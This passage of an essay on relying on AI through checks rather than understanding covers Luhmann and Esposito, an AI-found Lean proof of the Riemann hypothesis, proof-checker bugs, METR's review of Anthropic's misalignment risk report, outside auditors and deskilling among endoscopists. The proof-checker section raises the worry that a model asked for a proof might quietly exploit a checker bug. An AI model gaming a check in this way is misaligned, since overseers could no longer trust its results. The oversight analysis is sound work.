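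Spreen gives the example of a train driven by an algorithm. The passengers would go on working, phoning and daydreaming, and if the train stopped they would grumble about the railway as they do now. The example supports the third step, at least from the passengers' side.

Luhmann's test, however, requires knowing what the decision would have been without the machine. A bank that has never had clerks check every card payment before it goes through has no earlier practice to compare the network with. Clerks can review a sample, but agreement with them is the wrong standard if the network does the job better.

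Treating people and computers as interchangeable also overlooks whatever the computer doesn't receive as data. Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*, connects this view with cybernetics, which describes both living things and machines as processors of information. He argues that this view works only after an interface has turned part of the world into data, and that society tends to forget the rest. For example, the bank's valuation system may receive a house's floor area and postcode but no record of the damp that a surveyor can smell in the cellar.

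### Luhmann's open question

By 1997 Luhmann was treating the computer as a special case. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, quotes a passage from *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* in which Luhmann observed that people build and program computers, yet how computers work remains opaque to minds and to communication, even though computers affect both. In his theory, communication had been structurally coupled only to minds, and he now called the computer the one alternative already in sight.

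Luhmann wanted to know what would follow if computers formed connections of their own with minds and with communication. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether computers work like minds or could outdo them. He admitted that he could not foresee the consequences of such connections, and he advised all theorists of society to leave room for them.

Harth and Lorenz (2017), in *„Hello World“*, quote another remark from the same book, that someone who enters data into a computer doesn't know what another person will get out of it, and wouldn't need the computer if he did. Unlike a printed book, which passes on the words its author wrote, a computer can change what people put into it. None of this refutes the third step, but it does mean that a supporter of the argument can't cite Luhmann's later work as if he had accepted that step.

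### Communication without understanding

In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, the Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who also co-wrote the glossary by Baraldi and colleagues, offers one way to fill the place Luhmann left open. In her view, recent programs succeed because programmers have stopped trying to imitate human intelligence. Translation programs, for example, began to work well when programmers stopped teaching them grammar and had them search large amounts of multilingual text for regularities. A program can now translate from Chinese even though neither it nor its programmers know the language.

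Esposito argues that such programs can still take part in communication. Following Luhmann, she denies that communication requires two people to end up with the same thought. Readers of her article use it to form their own thoughts, which depend on their history and interests. The tenant can likewise use a chatbot's answer to decide what to do about her deposit, even if the chatbot understood neither the question nor the answer. The intelligence comes from the people who write the training texts, tune the system and provide feedback.

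Esposito's claim that algorithms understand nothing of the content is open to doubt. A model that goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin seems to do more than find familiar strings of words. But her main point still holds, because the tenant can use the answer either way. She doesn't infer that such answers are safe to use. She notes that even programmers often can't follow how an algorithm reaches its result, and asks how anyone is to control it. A system told to drastically reduce workplace injuries, for instance, might suggest closing the factories permanently.

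Hippe recounts that Esposito largely rejected the idea of computers as partners in communication in 2001, but accepted it for learning algorithms in 2017. Harth and Lorenz criticise a condition in her earlier account, that sooner or later somebody has to understand what the computer produces. They think it is enough that communication continues. On their view, an online shop's book recommendation counts as understood by the time the customer presses the order button. That may be enough for a theory of communication, but Esposito's earlier condition is worth keeping for anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a result, because an order doesn't show that the recommendation was good.

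Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation*, objects that exchanges with algorithms replace communication rather than being a new form of it. To understand a message as a message, people have to attribute it to someone, and he argues that this becomes impossible with an algorithm that countless users have helped to shape. He quotes a lecture in which Luhmann described people calling up information on a screen and recombining it, asked "Who is now communicating with whom?", and said he had no answer.

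If an adviser at the tenants' association writes that the tenant may have to pay for "unreasonable wear", she can ring him and ask what he meant. A chatbot asked the same question will generate more text, but there may have been no intention behind its first answer. Höntsch goes too far, though, if he means that nobody can take responsibility for such a message. He himself draws on Gehlen's view that actions become attributable through the institutions that make them possible. The association could publish the chatbot's answers under its own name and take responsibility for them, as a newspaper does for an unsigned article.

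### Could a language model be a system of its own?

Some writers go further than Esposito and describe technology as a whole, or ChatGPT in particular, as an autopoietic system, meaning that it produces and maintains itself through its own operations. If they were right, AI might belong beside science and law as a system the rest of society depends on. Zönnchen and colleagues reject this idea because a neural network in operation depends on people to build it and on inputs from outside, and can't reproduce its own components.

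Zönnchen and colleagues also look for what Luhmann called re-entry, in which a system applies its basic distinction to itself. Scientists do this when they ask whether their own methods for telling true from untrue are sound. A language model may write "Is this step correct?" in the middle of a calculation, but Zönnchen and colleagues see no real reflection in this, because the model produces those words as a plausible continuation. They conclude that language models are neither mere tools nor systems that make sense of anything for themselves.

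They offer no experiment to support this conclusion and admit that they can't rule out re-entry altogether. The question matters little to someone who only wants a correct answer. If a model writes out a check that catches a wrong sum, the check is useful whether or not it counts as reflection.

Their account of what a model selects for matters more for the third step. Scientists select for truth and land registries for ownership, but on this account a language model selects for plausible continuations of a text. A plausible sentence about deposits may then enter a chain in which everyone treats it as true. The account fits the early stages of training better than the later ones, because developers now also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. In those fields, training also selects for correctness, but it is harder to write a program that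 checks advice about one tenant's deposit.

Zönnchen and colleagues add that models rely on others for reflection. Users send feedback, policymakers debate rules, and companies adjust how they train and deploy the models. A court, by contrast, can review its own procedures.

An AI system also differs from an institution in Berger and Luckmann's sense, because an institution begins with people's expectations of one another. If a land registry enters the wrong owner, the true owner can insist on a correction, and nearly everyone will agree that the registry owes her one. If a bank's AI system undervalues her house, she can't hold the system to any duty and can complain only to the bank. AI results therefore enter the chain much as readings from the bank's equipment do, except that they may be worded like a colleague's opinion.

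### Trivial and non-trivial machines

People can rely on equipment only if they know roughly what to expect from it. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster distinguished two kinds of machine. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which earlier inputs may have changed. People are non-trivial in this sense, since they may laugh at a joke the first time they hear it and groan the third time.

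A box with four buttons and four lights, in which each button switches on one light, shows how much difference an internal state makes. If the box is trivial, there are 4⁴, or 256, ways to wire it, and anyone can find out which one was used by pressing each button once.

Now suppose the box has two internal states, and that pressing a button can change the state as well as switch on a light. For each of the eight combinations of button and state, the maker can choose one of four lights and one of two next states, which gives 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, possible designs. With four internal states there are 16¹⁶, or about 18 quintillion. Pressing each button once no longer reveals the design, and someone who has watched the box for an hour may still be wrong about the next light.

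Harth and Lorenz note that an ordinary computer looks at first like a trivial machine, which fits Luhmann's idea of technology as functioning simplification. Spreen suggests that people may distrust robots because they are becoming more like non-trivial machines, whose output nobody can predict with certainty.

Strictly speaking, a trained network that no longer changes is still a trivial machine. As Zönnchen and colleagues note, its output for a given input is reproducible in theory, allowing for the random numbers it uses. But a chatbot's input usually includes the whole conversation, so the tenant may ask the same question twice and get two different answers. Nobody can try every input either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only 20 items. A network can therefore be trivial by definition and still be as hard for its users to predict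 as a non-trivial machine.

This alone doesn't rule AI out of the chains in which people rely on one another, because judges and doctors are non-trivial too. Gehlen saw that institutions make people predictable. Statutes and courts of appeal, for example, let litigants plan around the law without knowing what mood the judge is in.

These arrangements also benefit from long experience of how people go wrong. Lawyers know that a judge may be tired, hurried or prejudiced, and courts have rules to limit the damage. A network might handle a thousand leases sensibly and then misread the next because the tenant's name is also the name of a month, a mistake for which courts don't need a rule with human judges. Users have had only a few years to learn which mistakes to expect from networks, and they may have to relearn some of them when the company replaces the model.

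The fourth step is thus more convincing for some AI systems than for others. A bank that checks its network's estimates of house prices against later sales relies on the network much as a doctor relies on lithium. The tenant, however, has no record of how the current model handles disputes about deposits. Taking tablets and riding in lifts without understanding them gives her no reason to believe the model's answer.

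## Checks that stand in for understanding

The tenant would have reason to act on the chatbot's answer if someone competent had checked it, even if nobody could explain how the model produced it. A substitute check is a test, an audit, a proof check or a liability rule that supports a user's reliance on a result without helping them understand it. The Danish lithium trial was one such check, and the bank's count of fraud warnings that proved correct is another. These checks vary greatly in strength. A computer can now check every step of a mathematical proof, leaving very little to anyone's judgement, but a reviewer deciding whether an AI company's models are dangerous can offer only a best guess.

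### A proof that came without an explanation

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and there is one natural way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of 1/2. Knowing where the zeros lie helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

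Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an article. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. For comparison, Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, has 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. An older formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can be packed, has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of combined human work.

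A proof checker works through an argument one small step at a time. Suppose a proof contains the statements "every multiple of six is even" and "42 is a multiple of six", and concludes that 42 is even. The checker puts 42 into the general statement, checks symbol by symbol that its condition matches the second statement, and accepts the conclusion. If the proof concluded instead that 44 is even, the checker would reject the step, because nothing in the proof supports it, even though it is true. The checker only manipulates symbols according to rules, which is the kind of game Husserl complained algebra could become.

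It therefore does not matter who or what wrote the proof. As with the script for renaming photographs, the reasons for relying on it are in the code, and anyone with a large enough computer can test them.

### What people still have to read

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it proves what people think it proves. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained this difference eight days before Alpöge's release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

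A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, since nobody could then prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because there may then be a valid proof of something nobody wanted to know. So somebody has to read the statement and the definitions of the words in it.

An AI company recently had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it, presumably because a list with a wrong entry would be false and have no proof.

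Readers can also be misled about which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

With the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the work was unusually easy. Mathlib contained the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the statement. In words, it is hardly longer than the textbook version: if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

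People still have to trust the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects each step. Mistakes in the rest of Lean do no harm as long as the kernel rejects bad steps.

### How mathematicians checked it

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from Buzzard's article. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then put Mathlib's statement into a separate file, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. The checkers worked from an export because Lean code can contain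 programs, and a malicious one might have interfered with the check.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He started from the archive Alpöge had published, and all 175,187 files compiled. He also searched them for unproved assumptions, because Lean lets an author declare axioms. A careless or dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

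Rubinstein ran his check with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if others had to take his result on trust, but he published his scripts and a dated log. Others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran their own checks and reached the same conclusion.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The compact edition was short enough for Rubinstein to check it with all six kernels that come with Lean, and all six had accepted it after five hours.

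The shorter version adds little evidence that the theorem is true, because it rewrites the same argument. It mainly helps people who want to read the proof. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, the original would take more than 20 years to read, and the 76,000 lines of the shorter version would take a little over five weeks. Nobody could follow difficult mathematics at that speed, but a group of specialists can at least hope to get through the shorter version.

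### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Alpöge at first wrote that a version in ordinary language would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he expected most of those pages to be unnecessary.

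Mathematicians were frank about how little of the argument they understood. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluid flow that came with a proof people could read, and the least was the Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collected other early reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, and the journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

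Partial understanding came quickly. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a certain sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that the guide derives from known theorems. The guide breaks the main inequality down into thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but it proves none of them outright and so does not prove the inequality. A number theorist who reads the guide can see why the theorem follows from the inequality, but still has to rely on the Lean code for the inequality itself.

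For many purposes it is enough to know that a theorem holds. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those consequences are now established. In 1976, for instance, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers. To prove that it always works, he had to assume a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers that form for the functions that matter here. A programmer who uses Miller's test today can rely on the theorem without reading the 76,000-line proof.

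Mathematicians want more than that. They had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain ideas they could use on other problems, but they cannot reuse ideas from code that nobody understands. Another AI proof, of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, shows what they are missing. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already made sense of that proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering".

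The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that people need to be able to grasp and share a proof if it is to justify a mathematical belief. A traditional proof gives its reader reasons that do not depend on anybody's word, because she can in principle check the whole argument herself. They grant that in practice mathematicians borrow results from fields they do not know, and that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes.

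The mathematician Benjamin Friedman expressed a similar doubt a week before the Riemann proof, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not say he knows such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman is right that most people have to rely on authority here, as Hardwig's patient relies on her cardiologist. But anyone who doubts the Lean community can download the files and repeat the check, without having to find another expert as the patient would. "Empty triumph" is also too harsh a description of a proof that settles so many dependent results at once.

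A readable proof can still be hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and that mathematicians were still working through it days later. Alpöge's code was safer to rely on than Masullo's draft, because nobody could say whether the draft was correct, even though it was written to be understood.

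### A question with no proof checker

Few questions that matter outside mathematics can be stated exactly enough for a computer to check the answer. Whether an AI company's models might cause a catastrophe, for example, cannot be stated that exactly. Many researchers worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

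METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. A judgement that rests mainly on limited capability can be correct and still need revising every few months as models become more capable.

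METR was much more critical of how Anthropic supported its conclusion. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

A simple calculation shows why this second doubt is so damaging. Suppose a reader begins by thinking low and high risk equally likely, and the company's methods find low risk in 95 of 100 cases where the risk really is low. If they also find low risk in 5 of 100 cases where the risk is high, the finding raises the reader's probability of low risk from 50 to 95 per cent. If they do so in 60 of 100 such cases, the probability rises only to 61 per cent. These numbers are invented, and much of the problem is that nobody knows the real ones.

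Mathematicians had agreed beforehand on the statement that the Riemann proof had to establish, whereas people can disagree about what counts as a low risk of catastrophe. The whole proof was public, but Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. METR saw them, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than even a careful reader of the published evidence would have concluded.

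### Who may look inside the companies

If the decisive evidence is confidential, someone outside the company has to be allowed to see it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish.

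The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is in one respect. The law prevents a bank from sending its examiners home, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company chose to let them in. Even so, the arrangement directly addresses the weakness METR had found, because staff inside the company can look at examples that nobody has selected for them.

A month later, OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A company can replace a model within months, so a delayed warning may come too late to help the people who used that model. If the agreed scope covers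 only testing models, the assessor may learn nothing about how the company guards them.

Formal audits are also planned. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before there are common standards to audit against. Because the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors, the contract could largely determine what an auditor may see and publish.

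The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes a new Illinois law as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models. The audits begin in 2028. Because the law requires them, a company cannot drop the audits when one becomes embarrassing. But their value to the public will depend on how deeply the auditors can investigate and how much of what they find is shared outside the company. Both are much clearer for the assessors already at work than for these auditors, who have not yet started.

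### Relying on the institutions around AI

Hardly anyone will read an auditor's report on the model behind their bank's decisions. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most research on trust in AI has overlooked this. Most people meet AI inside other products, often without noticing, and are "subject to AI" more than they are users of it, like the man whose loan application failed because of a score he had never heard of. Researchers had instead pictured a user who gets to know one system, judges how able and honest it seems, and decides whether to risk using it.

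Knowles and Richards therefore think that the public can relate to AI only as an institution. They mean the wider arrangement of rules for AI and people with the power to enforce them, not the companies. Someone who relates to AI this way needs no opinion about any particular model, just as a patient needs none about a particular batch of tablets. Drawing on Luhmann's idea of system trust and on Giddens, they add that people judge such an arrangement by how they see it working. If companies break the rules and nobody punishes them, the rules lose their force for everyone who sees it.

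They concluded that, without such regulation, the public had good reason not to trust AI, and that explaining how models work would not change this. They wanted companies to keep documentation that outsiders could audit. This version of the relief thesis is more demanding than one that only points to what people already rely on, because the institutions have to exist and do their work first.

Their account is less helpful on how the public could tell a working regulator from one that only looks busy. A regulator that fines a company twice a year is visibly enforcing its rules, whether there were two offences that year or two hundred, and only someone who looks for offences independently can tell which.

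### Explanations read through Luhmann

Companies could also try to explain results to people. Researchers in explainable AI build tools that describe why a model reached a result. Many produce counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the outcome. The loan applicant might learn that he would have got the money if he had earned 200 euros more a month.

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, use Luhmann's theory to explain why explanation tools often disappoint. In that theory, only communication can communicate, so neither a model's calculations nor a person's brain activity can enter a conversation. An explanation tool turns the way the model sorted a case into something people can discuss. Each listener then understands it in her own way. The applicant wants to know what to do next, while a lawyer would ask whether the reason is lawful. Keenan and Sokol conclude that no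 single fixed explanation will serve everybody, and that people should be able to ask the tool further questions and get answers.

Like Esposito, Keenan and Sokol do not require perfect understanding. For them, an explanation only has to let people accept or reject what they are told with enough confidence for the situation. This is a sensible account of how people use explanations, and it fits how the woman with high blood pressure listens to her doctor. But such confidence can be misplaced, as with Claude's explanation that it carried the one. Keenan and Sokol note that tools that add explanations to an existing model often cannot guarantee that those explanations are correct.

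A bank can test some explanations of its model's decisions. One might be that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned 200 euros more. The bank can enter his details again with the higher income and see whether the model approves the loan. If it does, the explanation was right about this case, even though nobody understands the model any better than before. The bank can't test a vaguer explanation, such as that the model "considered his overall financial situation".

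### Healthy distrust

Someone might have good reason to be wary of a model even if it passes every test of this kind. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates a person's risk of future illnesses and that independent agencies have certified against all the usual requirements. A health insurer uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues think the customer may be justified in distrusting the system despite the certificates.

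They give several possible reasons. The insurer has an incentive to overcharge her, because it earns more if the system overestimates her risk. She cannot see how the system arrived at her score. She may also believe that no machine should make such a serious decision.

These reasons call for different responses. Evidence could remove the suspicion raised by the insurer's incentive, for example if an outsider compared the illnesses predicted for several thousand customers with those they later had. The secrecy of the score might also matter less to her after such a comparison. She would still object to machines making the decision, because that objection is about who should decide, not how accurate the score is.

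Paaßen and colleagues hold that trust and distrust of the same system can exist side by side, and they do not recommend distrusting everything. Someone may trust a translation program with a menu and distrust it with a contract, and be right in both cases. Distrust can also simplify life, as trust does, since a person who never lets a chatbot near her contracts has one decision fewer to make. But Luhmann pointed out that distrust usually takes more effort than trust, which limits how much of it anyone can keep up. The insurer's customer may be wary, but that will change her premium only if she can take her concerns to a regulator or a court.

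### Who checks the checkers

Whenever people rely on a result because a checker approved it, rather than because they understand it, they need some reason to rely on the checker. The Lean community had to take this problem seriously in the summer of 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any whole number eventually leads to 1: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Mathematicians have long believed the conjecture is true. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that in July Ramana Kumar produced a proof that it is false. Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. It passed only because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

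Paulson, a longtime developer of a rival system, was pessimistic about independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error of this kind after the main kernel had missed it. He compared using them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare won't start either. His observation is a fair warning against relying on the number of checkers alone, but it is weaker evidence that they are useless, since people had found very few such errors in Lean before 2026.

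According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), bugs in proof checkers became an urgent concern because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might quietly exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless asked to, but he thought the only real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

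Breitner built a proof checker called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. A month later, con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel, the program that had contained the bugs, checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If the kernel had another bug, and Claude's proof about con-leche happened to depend on it, con-leche might be faulty too. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a mistake, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. For a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to get through now, several programs would have to go wrong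 in ways that happened to favour the same false theorem. Williams goes slightly too far in writing that the proof could fail only in this way, because the statement being proved could also be wrong, though here it had been public for more than a year.

The chain of proofs must end in an assumption. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The proof about con-leche assumes that a certain version of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. Mathematicians are content to stop there, since a contradiction in set theory would put far more than one theorem in doubt.

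People can also stop asking for further checks when anyone with doubts can repeat the last one. Someone who relies on the Riemann proof doesn't need to run six kernels herself. She can reasonably suppose that if one of them had rejected the proof, one of the dozens of people who tried would have said so, since many mathematicians would have been glad to report it.

METR's review of Anthropic has no comparable support. A reader who doubts the review cannot repeat it, because she cannot see the withheld examples. A second assessor with the same access could repeat it, and if both assessors were free to publish their disagreements, readers would have some protection against the mistakes of either. Ordinarily, events also check a reviewer's judgment. An engineer who keeps approving bridges that crack will lose her reputation, but events would prove METR wrong about catastrophic risk only if the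 catastrophe happened.

Liability is another way to end the regress. If an AI company has to pay for the damage its models do, its insurer will spend money to find out whether the auditors are any good. This could work well for wrongly refused loans or bad advice about a deposit, but it works poorly for a catastrophe. No insurer could pay for the damage, and a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to care how large the bill would be.

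## What is lost when a task is handed over

Many checks on AI need people who could still do the work without it. A clerk who reviews a sample of a bank's fraud warnings can judge them because she used to check payments herself. If people lose such skills once a machine takes over, relying on AI slowly weakens the checks that made this reliance reasonable. Defenders of relief, however, expect that people who no longer have to think about routine work will think about more important things.

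The British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, that it is a mistake to tell people always to think about what they are doing. He wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle, with fresh horses and at decisive moments. Whitehead gave no measurements to support this, and neither did Gehlen for his similar claim about habit.

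Whitehead was writing about mathematical symbols. A girl who has practised algebra can move a term across an equation without thinking, but she still moves it herself, and if the answer looks odd she can go back and take the step slowly. Her brother, who gives the equation to a chatbot, also gets an answer without thinking, but he hasn't performed any operation. Both save effort, but only the girl has a skill to fall back on. The fresh horses in Whitehead's cavalry comparison also need exercise, because a horse that never leaves the stable is rested but unfit to charge.

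### Taking over when the machine fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and power stations, arguing that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

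Even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over the process is even harder than watching it. An operator who ran a chemical process by hand knew how quickly the temperature changed when he turned a valve. After a few years of watching a computer do it, he may turn the valve too far, then too far back. He also has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than he did when he ran it on an ordinary day.

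Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automatic plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors would not have. A plant can therefore run well for years on skills that nobody there is still learning. A very reliable machine makes this worse, because its operators get hardly any practice. She suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators, as airlines train pilots.

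Losing a skill matters only where somebody has to take over when the tool fails. Most people have forgotten how to do long division, but if a calculator breaks they can pick up another one. A doctor whose tool fails during an examination can't always get a replacement.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

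Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

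Before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After its introduction, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The drop was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But something other than AI might have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. She also suspects that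 the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against attributing the drop to AI alone.

Another reason for caution is that when the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This is also below their old rate, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without the software. A loss of skill could also lower both, but only if the software made up for just part of the loss.

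*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because the doctor estimates the size by eye.

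| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly did better with AI. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. At the time of their tests, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up.

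This is encouraging, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from about 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had more practice by then, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Bainbridge's worry is plausible for endoscopy, but nobody has yet established how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

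### What students learn from an AI tutor

Students are a different case because they don't yet have the skill to lose. Several randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses, and their results differ. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

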